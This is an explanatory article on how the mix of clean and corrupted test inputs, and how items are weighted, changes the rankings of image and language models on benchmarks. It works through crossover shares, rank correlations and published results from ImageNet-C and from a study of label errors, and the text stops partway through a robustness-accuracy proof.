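# How the mix of clean and corrupted test inputs changes model rankings

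## What a benchmark score averages over

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs, each with a correct answer. Researchers run several models on it and rank them by the fraction of inputs each one answers correctly. People choosing a model often start from such a ranking. The ranking depends on the test inputs as well as the models, and changing the inputs is sometimes enough to reverse it.

Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026), in *uTHCD-C*, trained nine image classifiers to recognise single handwritten Tamil characters, then tested each one on unaltered images and on copies damaged in ten different ways. Of two fairly small neural networks in the group, RegNet got 97.73% of the unaltered images right and SqueezeNet got 95.74%. On images with random noise in every pixel (Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), SqueezeNet's accuracy fell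 only slightly, to 94.91%, while RegNet's fell to 68.35%.

Asking which of the two is better gets no answer until somebody says what images the model will receive. An archive with good scanners should prefer RegNet. An office whose scanner produces noise like this should prefer SqueezeNet, and an office that receives both kinds of image needs to know roughly how many of each. (There is sometimes an easy way out. A third model, ConvNeXt, beat both of them on both tests, though it processed images at about an eighth of RegNet's speed.)

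The *evaluation distribution* is the mix of input types in a test and how much each type counts toward the score. A *clean* input is left as it was originally collected. A *corrupted* input has noise, blur, typos, rewording or something similar added, but its correct answer stays the same. For example, a noisy picture of a frog is still a picture of a frog. An *adversarial* input also keeps its correct answer, but someone has deliberately found an alteration that makes a particular model fail. Inputs to language models can be corrupted too, and *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changing a prompt without changing its meaning can substantially affect both the models' scores and their ranking.

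### Accuracy as an expectation

Write *f* for a model, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct answer and *P* for the evaluation distribution. The model's accuracy is the probability that it gives the correct answer to an input drawn at random from *P*:

$$\text{Acc}_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

Accuracy is the expected value, or probability-weighted average, of a quantity that equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general form, the expected loss over the test distribution, where the loss measures how far an output is from the correct one. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the expected loss is the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy.

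If the inputs fall into kinds (clean photographs, noisy ones, blurred ones), the same quantity splits into a sum:

$$\text{Acc}_P(f) = \sum_k w_k\, a_k(f)$$

Here $a_k(f)$ is the model's accuracy on inputs of kind *k*, and $w_k$ is the weight that kind gets in the score, with the weights adding up to 1. The weights don't depend on the model. Whoever assembled the test chose them, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice.

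A benchmark score estimates how well a model would do across all possible inputs by averaging its results on a limited number of items. Counting every item equally makes sense if the items are a random sample from the distribution of interest. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that this is generally not so for language models, because the distribution of interest varies with the use. They illustrate this with an imaginary benchmark of 12 prompts, seven of them about mathematics, on which a model that excels at mathematics ranks first until the prompts are weighted differently. They then reweighted four real benchmarks, using clusters of prompts on which models tended to succeed or fail together. Changing only the weights, and not the inputs, moved models by as many as five places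 out of 14. Those models were of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation and have long since been replaced, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

A test is *in-distribution* when its inputs come from the same source as the training data. Any difference between the test inputs and the training data is a *distribution shift*. Corruption is one way to produce a shift. Yu and colleagues list many others, including new artistic styles, new backgrounds and photographs from new locations.

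### Comparing two rankings

With more than two models, some pairs may switch order while others don't, so a single number is useful for measuring how closely two rankings agree.

*DINOv3* (2025), the paper on an image model of the same name, gives scores for several strong image models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet-C score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which measures a model's error relative to that of a reference model, so lower is better.

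| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean rank | ImageNet-C mCE | Corrupted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 1 | 22.7 | 2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 2 | 30.0 | 4 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 3 | 19.6 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 4 | 24.1 | 3 |

Four models make six pairs. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the same order on both tests, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. PEcore is ahead of both SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 on both tests, and DINOv3 is ahead of DINOv2 on both. The other three pairs are in opposite orders, so τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0. Identical rankings would give 1 and reversed rankings −1. At 0, knowing which of two models leads on clean photographs doesn't help predict which leads on damaged ones.

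Spearman's ρ uses the ranks themselves. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The differences here are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so their squares sum to 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/60, which is again 0.

Four models are a tiny sample, and these four make the disagreement look larger than it is. The same results include mCE figures for nine models, and over all nine τ is about 0.5. The two models with the lowest clean accuracy are also among the three worst on damaged photographs, which by itself makes the two rankings more similar.

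One also has to check what exactly went into each ranking. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, gave 21 forecasting models input histories with simulated faults, such as sensor failures and blocks of missing readings, and found a negative correlation between accuracy on clean data and robustness. It is tempting to read this as "the accurate models do worst on faulty data". But robustness there means relative degradation, the growth of a model's error compared with its own error on clean data, and a model can degrade more than a rival and still end up ahead of it. With invented numbers: an error that goes from 10 to 20 has doubled, an error that goes from 20 to 30 has grown by only half, and yet the first model has the lower error both times. (Some of the falls were real enough. The model with the second-lowest clean error became the worst of all under faults.)

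### Four things called robustness

Researchers use the word "robustness" to mean different things, which causes more trouble than the statistics do. According to *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020), they differ mostly in what they want the word to capture, rather than in their views on theory or evidence. At least four of these meanings appear in discussions of benchmarks.

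The one that matters most for mixed test sets is average accuracy on corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined it formally under the name *corruption robustness*. Let *D* be the distribution that the training data came from, let *C* be a set of corruption functions, each of which turns an input *x* into a damaged version *c*(*x*), and let $\mathbb{P}_C(c)$ approximate how often corruption *c* occurs in the real world. Then corruption robustness is

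$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy on inputs made by applying randomly drawn corruptions to clean inputs, with each corruption drawn according to its real-world frequency. For a finite list of corruptions, this is the earlier weighted sum with real-world frequencies as the weights. Fog should count for more in a test of ferry cameras than in a test of document scanners. The average covers only corrupted inputs and does not account for how many clean inputs the model will see, so corruption robustness alone cannot determine which model is better for a mixture.

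Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to approximate the definition, but it weights its 15 types of corruption equally instead of by how often they occur in practice. A plain average over the ten types in the Tamil benchmark does the same, and this choice determines whether RegNet or SqueezeNet ranks higher. Averaging the accuracies that Preethi and colleagues published for all ten types puts SqueezeNet ahead, 62.7% to 59.2%. But RegNet is ahead on eight of the ten, by less than five points each time. SqueezeNet leads only on Gaussian noise (82.2% to 59.3%) and on shot noise, a grain that imitates the randomness of light (60.6% to 26.8%), but those leads are wide enough to put its average above RegNet's. The two types of noise make up 20% of the average. If they made up less than about 9% of the damaged images that an archive received, with both equally common and the other eight types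 equally common, RegNet would lead on corrupted images as well as on clean ones.

Stability, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on the correct answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich define *perturbation robustness* as the probability that a model gives the same answer before and after a small change, $\Pr(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x))$, averaged over the kinds of change ε. A model that gives every image the same label is therefore perfectly stable. Ordinary models are less stable. ResNet-18, for example, had a 15.6% chance of changing its answer from one frame to the next as an image gradually changed in scale. Accuracy on corrupted images and stability can also move in opposite directions. A network called VGG-19 becomes more accurate on corrupted images but less stable under small changes with the addition of batch normalisation, a technique that standardises the signals inside a network.

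Then there is accuracy under the worst change that an adversary can find. One common definition, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,d(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

where *L* is the loss, *d* measures the distance between two inputs and ε is now a limit on how far the adversary may go. The maximum sits inside the average, so every input gets its own worst alteration, however rare that alteration would be in nature. This changes how one has to measure. For an average over corruptions, a few hundred or a few thousand random draws often suffice. For the worst case they don't: as Carlini and colleagues point out, if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Someone has to search for the bad alteration,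 and an unsuccessful search may only mean that the search was weak.

Adversarial testing also changes what the score averages over. Since the alterations are tailored to each model, two models do not face the same inputs, and their scores are not averages over a shared distribution. *RobustBench* (2020), a set of public leaderboards, lists clean and robust accuracy side by side and keeps adversarial attacks and common corruptions on separate boards. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that adversarial examples are insufficient for assessing robustness in the real world. That seems right, because an adversarial search looks for the nearest input at which the model's answer changes, and the distance to that input doesn't give the probability that ordinary noise will produce such an input.

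Zhao and colleagues define a worst-case risk that is a compromise between average-case and adversarial evaluation. For each combination of fault settings, such as when the fault starts, how long it lasts and how strong it is, they average over all the inputs, then take the worst of those averages. This measure identifies the worst conditions for a model without requiring a separate attack on each input.

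The last of the four is accuracy on newly collected, uncorrupted natural photographs. A model that handles artificial corruption well won't necessarily do well on these. *DINOv3* reports that the older DINOv2 handles artificial corruptions better than SigLIP 2 (an mCE of 24.1 against 30.0) but gets only 66.4% right on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, against SigLIP 2's 78.6%. The name ImageNet-A is misleading because the A stands for "Adversarial", but the dataset contains natural photographs selected for being hard, not images altered to defeat the model under test.

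### How often and how badly

The *corrupted share*, written α, is the fraction of the total score that comes from corrupted inputs. *Severity* is how badly those inputs are damaged. Either can change a ranking, and calling one test "noisier" than another can confuse the two.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Model A gets 96% of clean images right, 94% of lightly blurred ones and 60% of heavily blurred ones. Model B gets 93%, 92% and 88%. Let 20% of the images be blurred. If the blur is light, A scores 95.6% and B scores 92.8%. If the blur is heavy, A scores 88.8% and B scores 92.0%. The share has stayed where it was, and the order has reversed. (How the order depends on the share, with severity held fixed, takes a short formula of its own.)

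Both ImageNet-C and the Tamil benchmark grade severity from 1 to 5. In the Tamil benchmark, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise rises from 10 at level 1 to 60 at level 5. But level 3 of one corruption need not be as bad as level 3 of another, and a higher level of the same corruption need not be worse. The two mildest levels of "scale", which resizes an image and then restores its original size, do little damage, and levels 4 and 5 of "stroke thinning" produce identical images.

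Inputs from real use need separate measurements of share and severity. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), for example, draws on 39,181 pictures that blind people took with a phone app to get descriptions from sighted helpers. Crowdworkers marked which flaws they saw in a picture and, separately, whether its content was still recognisable enough to describe. The flaw marks give the share of flawed pictures, and the recognisability marks give a rough measure of severity. The recognisability marks also show where a picture stops counting as a corrupted input, because a picture that no sighted person can make out has no agreed correct answer to score a model against.

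## How the corrupted share decides which model ranks first

### The crossover share

The simplest mixed test has one group of clean inputs and one group of corrupted inputs. Suppose a model *f* gets a fraction $c_f$ of the clean inputs right and a fraction $r_f$ of the corrupted ones. If the corrupted share is α, the model's score is

$$S_f(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,c_f + \alpha\,r_f$$

The score is the weighted sum from the previous section with only two terms. It equals the clean accuracy at α = 0 and the corrupted accuracy at α = 1, and changes linearly in between.

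Now take two models, A, which is better on clean inputs, and B, which is better on corrupted ones. They tie when A's advantage on the clean part of the test is worth exactly as much as B's advantage on the corrupted part:

$$(1-\alpha)(c_A - c_B) = \alpha\,(r_B - r_A)$$

Solving for α gives the *crossover share*:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{c_A - c_B}{(c_A - c_B) + (r_B - r_A)}$$

When model A scores higher on clean inputs and model B scores higher on corrupted ones, their average scores over the whole test set are equal at one corrupted share. That share is A's lead on clean inputs divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead on corrupted inputs. A ranks first at any smaller share, and B at any larger one.

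In an invented example, model A gets 92% of clean inputs and 60% of corrupted inputs right, while model B gets 90% and 75%. A leads by 2 points on clean inputs and B leads by 15 on corrupted ones, so the models tie at α* = 2/17, or about 12%. If 5% of the score comes from corrupted inputs, A ranks first with 90.4% to B's 89.25%. If 20% does, B ranks first with 87.0% to A's 85.6%.

For example, in a batch of 15 clean and 2 corrupted inputs, A gets an average of 13.8 clean and 1.2 corrupted inputs right, while B gets 13.5 and 1.5. Both therefore average 15 out of 17. Adding one corrupted input would put B ahead, and adding one clean input instead would put A ahead.

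Only the gaps matter, so two much weaker models with scores of 52% and 20%, and 50% and 35%, would cross at the same share. The formula also shows why a small amount of corruption can be enough to reorder models that are nearly tied on clean inputs. If A's clean lead were half a point instead of two, the crossover share would fall from 12% to about 3%. (The same sensitivity makes α* hard to estimate when the clean gap is about as small as the sampling error, which a later section covers.)

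In the Tamil character comparison from the start of the previous section, RegNet led SqueezeNet by 1.99 points on unaltered images and trailed it by 26.56 points on images with Gaussian noise. The two models therefore tie when about 7% of images have that noise (1.99/28.55), and SqueezeNet is the better choice for an office where more than about one image in 14 does. If the damaged images were instead an even mixture of all ten types in that benchmark, where SqueezeNet's average lead was only about 3.5 points, the models would tie when roughly 36% of images were damaged.

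The line is straight only if $c_f$ and $r_f$ stay fixed as α changes, and in practice they might not. A scanner that is wearing out damages more pages, and damages them more severely, so $r_f$ falls as α rises. A model that keeps adapting to its inputs may have a different corrupted accuracy when corrupted inputs are common than when they are rare. In either case, one has to measure the accuracies again at the new share, because two models' accuracy curves could cross more than once.

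### More than two models

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so any pair of models changes order at most once as the corrupted share rises from 0 to 1. A pair changes order only if one model is better on clean inputs and the other is better on corrupted inputs. These are the pairs that the clean and corrupted rankings put in opposite orders, so if *X* of the *M* pairs change order and there are no ties, Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 1 − 2*X*/*M*. A low τ therefore means that many pairs change order, but it doesn't show the shares at which they do.

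When every model's line is drawn on one graph, the leader at each share is the model whose line is highest. The path along the highest lines is called the *upper envelope*. Each time the lead changes as α rises, the new leader has lower clean accuracy and higher corrupted accuracy than the old one. A model that loses the lead can't regain it, so *n* models can produce at most *n* − 1 changes of leader, although the whole ranking can have as many as *n*(*n* − 1)/2 reversals. Ten models could have up to 45 reversals, at most nine of which would change the leader.

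A *dominated model* is one that another model at least matches on both clean and corrupted inputs and beats on at least one of them. A dominated model can never rank first alone. Some models that aren't dominated are still not the best choice for any mix.

A third invented model, C, scores 91% on clean inputs and 66% on corrupted inputs. C beats A on corrupted inputs and B on clean inputs, so neither model is better than C on both. C ranks above B when the corrupted share is below 10%, and above A when the share is above about 14%. No share satisfies both conditions, so C never ranks first.

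| Corrupted share | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | A, C, B |
| 10% to 11.8% | A, B, C |
| 11.8% to 14.3% | B, A, C |
| Above 14.3% | B, C, A |

C comes closest to leading at the share where A and B tie, scoring 88.06% to their 88.24%. To lead at any share, C would need more than 67.5% on corrupted inputs, the halfway point between A and B, because its clean accuracy is halfway between theirs. Although no single model dominates C, a random mixture of A and B does. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two handles each input, they average 91% on clean inputs, the same as C, and 67.5% on corrupted inputs, which is higher than C's accuracy.

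### The same geometry in fraud detection

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, worked out this geometry for a different problem. They considered classifiers that sort cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate accounts. They pointed out that the builders of such classifiers rarely know how common fraud will be or exactly what each kind of mistake will cost. Picking the classifier with the lowest error rate on a test sample is risky, because a different one may be best once the frequency of fraud changes.

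They plot each classifier as a point. The height of the point is the true positive rate (TP), the fraction of fraudulent accounts that the classifier catches, and its horizontal position is the false positive rate (FP), the fraction of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags. Accuracy on legitimate accounts is 1 − FP. So if fraudulent accounts stand in for corrupted inputs and legitimate accounts for clean ones, overall accuracy is the same two-term sum as before. Two classifiers have the same expected cost when

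$$\alpha\,k_{\text{miss}}\,(TP_2 - TP_1) = (1-\alpha)\,k_{\text{alarm}}\,(FP_2 - FP_1)$$

Here α is the fraction of accounts that are fraudulent, $k_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a missed fraud, and $k_{\text{alarm}}$ is the cost of a false alarm. If both mistakes cost the same, the costs cancel, leaving the equation that gave the crossover share. Going from A to B raises TP by 15 points and FP by 2, so the two models tie when clean inputs outnumber corrupted ones by 7.5 to 1, as they do in the batch of 17.

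The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, roughly the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Provost and Fawcett show that a classifier is the best choice under some combination of frequencies and costs if and only if it lies on the upper-left boundary of the hull. A and B lie on that boundary, and C falls just inside it. They advise keeping every classifier on the boundary, deleting the others, and choosing among those that remain once the conditions are known. A new classifier can be discarded unless it extends the hull, and the old ones don't need to be retested.

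If mistakes are weighted by the harm they do, the corrupted share of a score can be very different from the fraction of inputs that are corrupted. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the positive cases carry a sixth of the weight. If a missed positive is 25 times as harmful as a false alarm, they carry five sixths. Similarly, a mistake on a corrupted input might do five times as much harm as a mistake on a clean one, for example if the blurred photographs were the ones taken in emergencies. B would then be the better choice as soon as 2.6% of the inputs were corrupted, instead of 12%.

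### Seven networks on ImageNet-C

The crossover formula needs accuracies or error rates, but published robustness results often give other measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested seven image networks trained only on undamaged ImageNet photographs. VGG-19 did better than ResNet-18 on clean images, getting 27.6% of them wrong compared with 30.2%. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 was ahead, with an mCE of 84.7 compared with 88.9 for VGG-19 (lower is better). The two must cross somewhere, but the formula can't use these mCE values to find where, because an mCE is not a percentage of images. It is calculated by dividing each network's errors by those of an old reference network, AlexNet.

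Undoing the division requires AlexNet's own error rates, which Hendrycks and Dietterich give in an appendix and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists to six decimal places. For example, AlexNet got 71.8% of pixelated images wrong. VGG-19's corruption error for pixelation is 102, so VGG-19 got 1.02 × 71.8%, or 73.2%, of them wrong. The last column below averages the error rates calculated this way for all 15 types of corruption.

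| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Corrupted error, recomputed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 61.0 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 64.5 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 66.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 73.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 82.1 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 78.9 |

The gap between VGG-19 and ResNet-18 is 2.6 points on clean inputs and 3.3 on corrupted ones, which puts the crossover share at about 44%. The published corruption errors are whole numbers, so this share could be off by a point or two. Using the mCE figures in the formula as if they were percentages would have given 38%.

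ResNet-18 becomes a better choice than VGG-19 only if a user expects more than about 44% of photographs to be damaged, a much higher crossover than the 12% in the invented example. A user could also avoid this choice, because ResNet-50 had the lowest error of the seven networks on both clean and corrupted images and so ranks first at every share. Only two of the 21 pairs in the table reverse, VGG-19 with ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet with AlexNet (at about 35%), which gives a τ of 0.81 between the clean and corrupted rankings.

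The 44% crossover also depends on the mix of corruptions, which here is 15 types in equal shares. If all the corrupted images were pixelated, the crossover would be at about 14%, because VGG-19 gets 73.2% of pixelated images wrong, compared with 57.4% for ResNet-18. If they were all JPEG-compressed, it would be at about a third. If they were all foggy, there would be no crossover, because VGG-19 makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on both foggy and clean images. Pixelation accounts for nearly a third of ResNet-18's average advantage on corrupted images, and excluding it from the average moves the crossover from 44% to about 52%.

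Someone could also set the corrupted share without meaning to. ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of each ImageNet validation image (15 types of corruption at five levels of severity). If someone pooled all of these with the originals and counted every image equally, the corrupted share would be 75/76, or 98.7%, and clean accuracy would have almost no influence on the ranking.

These seven networks date from the 2010s, and none is close to the best today. The same reasoning applies less exactly to the four stronger image models in the previous section, because that comparison used only each model's overall mCE. PEcore led DINOv3 by 0.9 points on clean ImageNet photographs, while DINOv3's mCE was 3.1 points lower. AlexNet's errors range from 56.5% (brightness) to 92.3% (impulse noise, which adds stray coloured pixels). If AlexNet was the reference there too, as is usual, and DINOv3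 did at least as well as PEcore on every type of damage, then DINOv3 led on damaged photographs by between 1.8 and 2.9 percentage points. The crossover then falls at a corrupted share between 24% and 34%. PEcore dominates SigLIP 2, and both PEcore and DINOv3 dominate DINOv2, so only PEcore and DINOv3 can rank first among these four on a mixture of ImageNet and ImageNet-C.

### An experiment that changed the share

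All the crossovers so far come from arithmetic on two published scores. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) varied the share of problem inputs and tracked how the ranking changed. Their problem inputs were undamaged photographs that ImageNet's annotators had labelled wrongly, so the study isn't evidence about corruption. But the mixture formula works for any two kinds of input, and the study is a useful example of what happens when one kind becomes more common.

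Northcutt and colleagues started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. A ResNet-50 estimated the probability of each class for each photograph. A technique called confident learning used those probabilities to estimate how often annotators had confused one class with another, and flagged the 5,440 photographs whose labels disagreed most strongly with the network. Five crowdworkers looked at each flagged photograph and chose the original label, the network's suggestion, both, or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it, which gave 2,916 errors. In 1,428 of those, a majority agreed on the network's suggestion, and these photographs became the "correctable" set. The researchers dropped the other 1,488 because they had no agreed answer to score a model against. That left 48,512 photographs, 2.9% of them correctable.

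They then ranked 34 pretrained networks. The ranking stayed essentially the same when they removed the mislabeled photographs from the test or corrected their labels, but it changed greatly when they tested only on the photographs whose wrong labels could be corrected. On those photographs, NASNet-large, a big network, matched the original wrong labels most often (19.6% of the time) and ranked 29th on the corrected labels, with 66.3% accuracy. ResNet-18, a small one, matched the wrong labels least often (6.5%) and ranked first on the corrected labels, with 82.4%.

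These results are consistent because each group of photographs counts in proportion to its share of the test. ResNet-18 beats NASNet-large by 16 points on 2.9% of the test photographs, but this adds less than half a point to its total score relative to NASNet-large. That isn't enough to overcome a large gap on clean photographs, so removing the 2.9% hardly matters.

To raise the share, Northcutt and colleagues discarded correctly labelled photographs at random while keeping all 1,428 correctable ones. They computed the expected score for each network with

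$$A(x) = \frac{A_{\mathcal C}\,|\mathcal C| + (1-x)\,A_{\mathcal B}\,|\mathcal B|}{|\mathcal C| + (1-x)\,|\mathcal B|}$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the correctable set, $\mathcal B$ is the set with no identified errors, $A_{\mathcal C}$ and $A_{\mathcal B}$ are the network's accuracies on them, and *x* is the fraction of $\mathcal B$ that they discarded. This is the two-term score from the start of the section, with the fraction of correctable photographs in place of α. Using the corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when the share reached 9%. The paper describes this as an increase of "just 6%", meaning six percentage points. The share had in fact tripled, and reaching it takes discarding about 69% of the correctly labelled photographs.

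The more powerful networks generally stayed ahead when scored on the original labels, whatever the corrupted share. So a team using its own badly labelled test set would see no reversal, and would keep choosing the bigger network even if the smaller one gave more correct answers.

Northcutt and colleagues tested two copies of ResNet-50, one from the software library PyTorch and one from Keras, and the 9% crossover seems to involve the weaker Keras copy. On the corrected labels, the PyTorch copy got 73.7% and came second of the 34, while the Keras copy got 66.8% and came 28th. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's table, ResNet-50 has a clean lead of 6.3 points over ResNet-18. With that lead and the PyTorch copy's 73.7%, the formula gives a crossover of about 42%. For the Keras copy to cross at 9%, its clean lead over ResNet-18 would have to be only about 1.5 points. If the published crossover does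 involve the Keras copy, it is poor evidence that small networks in general overtake large ones after a slight rise in labelling errors. Size also can't explain why the two copies ranked so far apart, because they have the same architecture.

### Whether the flagging network biased the result

The way photographs were selected for the correctable set may also bias the ranking. A photograph was included only if the flagging network leaned towards a different label and the crowdworkers agreed with it. If the network made the same mistake as the annotators, it would not have flagged the photograph. The flagging network should therefore do very well on this set, as should any network that makes similar mistakes. An equally accurate network that makes mistakes on different photographs will look worse than it is.

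This could account for some of NASNet-large's fall to 29th. It doesn't explain the ResNet-18 result nearly as well. The flagging network was a ResNet-50, so if anything the selection should have favoured ResNet-50, and yet ResNet-18 beat even the better copy by almost nine points. (The flagging network appears to have had some extra training on the test photographs, so it wasn't identical to either copy in the ranking.)

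ResNet-18's score is also strange because it is so far above the others. The networks in second to twelfth place all scored between 71.1% and 73.8%, including ResNet-34, the next size up in the same family, which got 72.6%. If small networks resist learning the annotators' mistakes, as Northcutt and colleagues suggest, we would expect scores to decline gradually as size increases. The bottom three places went to AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, which aren't powerful networks either. Northcutt and colleagues also report that the negative correlation between accuracy on the original labels and on the corrected ones disappears if a network gets credit for having the right label among its top five guesses.

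One way to check for bias would be to find label errors without using a network, and part of the study comes close to this. Expert reviewers examined one randomly chosen unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 classes and found that 3.2% had a clear alternative label. Since 89% of the photographs were unflagged, this implies about 1,400 more correctable errors, roughly as many as in the flagged set. Scoring the 34 networks on a large sample of these errors would show how much of the reversal remains. The test would still be imperfect because the experts, like the crowdworkers, were choosing between the original label and a network's suggestion.

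Northcutt and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and again found that small networks did better on the corrected labels. The correctable set contained only 18 photographs, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7 (both with batch normalisation).

### Reweighting by difficulty

Giving some test items more weight than others also changes the mix, even when the inputs aren't of two distinct kinds. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, kept the same test items and gave more weight to the difficult ones. They trained ten models on short expert reviews (SST-2) to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, then tested them on similar reviews and on long reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDb). The models ranged from ones that add up word representations to the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

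One study measured difficulty in three ways. The first was how often simple classifiers got an item wrong, on the theory that the items they get right contain superficial clues. The second was how little the item resembled the training data, and the third was based on the model's own confidence in its answer. The study sorted the IMDb reviews by each measure, divided them into seven equal groups, and weighted the groups differently. Eight of the ten models changed position under the superficial-clue measure, nine under the similarity measure, and six under the confidence measure. The changes under the confidence measure were slight, with three pairs of neighbours swapping places. Under the similarity measure, a small network called W2V-CNN overtook BERT and RoBERTa.

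Mishra and Arunkumar's score also subtracts points for wrong answers, which makes the effect of the weights look bigger than it is. If a right answer adds an item's weight and a wrong answer subtracts it, the final score is twice the weighted accuracy minus 100%, so a model with 85% weighted accuracy scores 70%. This penalty lowers scores without changing the models' order, so the reordering comes from the weights. But the penalty alone can account for much of the drop in scores that Mishra and Arunkumar describe as correcting "inflation".

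Another problem with the confidence measure is that each model's confidence determines how much each item counts in its own score. Two models are therefore scored with different weights and don't share an evaluation distribution, much as with adversarial inputs made separately for each model. The measure based on superficial clues uses the same weights for all ten models, but one version of it used features taken from RoBERTa, and a RoBERTa model was among the ten. The ranking may not be neutral if a model related to one of those being ranked determines which items count as hard, which is also the concern with the ResNet-50 that flagged ImageNet's labels.

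In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) changed which items were in the test instead of reweighting them. They sorted a benchmark's items by one feature at a time, such as length or difficulty, and cut each sorted list into ten equal slices. When they sorted by length, for example, one slice held the shortest tenth of the items and another held the longest. They tested 125 models this way on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage, and ten models on MNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

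Any tenth of a benchmark will give a slightly different ranking by chance. To allow for this, Kovatchev and Lease also drew 200 random subsets of the same size and used Kendall's τ to measure how much their rankings normally varied. They then counted the slices whose rankings differed by more than that.

| Feature | SQuAD slices with a changed ranking (of 10) | MNLI slices with a changed ranking (of 10) |
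|---|---|---|
| Annotator disagreement ("noise") | 9 | 1 |
| Difficulty | 7 | 7 |
| How well an item separates strong from weak models | 7 | 4 |
| Ambiguity to a model during training | 3 | 0 |
| Length | 2 | 0 |
| How unusual the wording is (perplexity) | 1 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Noise" here means disagreement among the human annotators, not damaged text, so the 9 out of 10 is not a finding about typos. The low counts for length and unusual wording show that a large change in the mix can leave a ranking nearly unchanged. The mixture formula predicts this when the models' relative strengths are about the same on both kinds of item, whatever the share of each.

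The difference between the two benchmarks is probably due partly to the number of models. Kovatchev and Lease suggest that the MNLI ranking was more stable because it included only ten models. This is plausible, since the 125 models on the other benchmark scored between 77 and 92, leaving many pairs with only a small clean gap. Each slice also consists entirely of items from one part of the range, so the results show that rankings change somewhere between the original mix and a very different one, but not at what point.

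Kovatchev and Lease compared two SQuAD models slice by slice. Both scored 90 on the full benchmark using F1, a measure of how closely an answer overlaps with the correct one, but one did better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. Because the models tie on the full benchmark, its mix of easy and hard questions is their crossover point. A test with a somewhat larger share of hard questions would put the model that is better on hard questions ahead, and a somewhat smaller share would reverse the ranking.

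## Why a model can gain on corrupted inputs and lose on clean ones

When two models switch rank order as the share of corrupted inputs changes, the cause may be that their designs are unrelated. Training alone can also cause the switch, because a change that makes a model more robust may stop it from using information that helped on clean inputs.

### Weak features that an adversary can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task in which this trade-off is unavoidable. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has *d* + 1 numerical features. The first feature equals the correct class with probability *p*, say 95%, and otherwise equals the opposite class. Each of the other *d* features is mostly noise, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre shifted a tiny distance η from zero towards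 the correct class.

Suppose there are *d* = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. A single weak feature then predicts the class correctly only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is correct 99.9% of the time, because averaging shrinks the noise to 0.01 while leaving the centre at 0.03. A classifier built for clean accuracy should therefore use the average and ignore the first feature, which is correct only 95% of the time.

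An adversary that can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, cannot flip the first feature, which is always +1 or −1. But it can shift all the weak features in the same direction, which moves their centre from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The classifier that uses the average then drops from 99.9% accuracy to about 0.1%, while one that uses only the first feature stays at 95%. The two are equally accurate when the adversary alters about 5% of inputs.

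A cleverer classifier can't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{attacked accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

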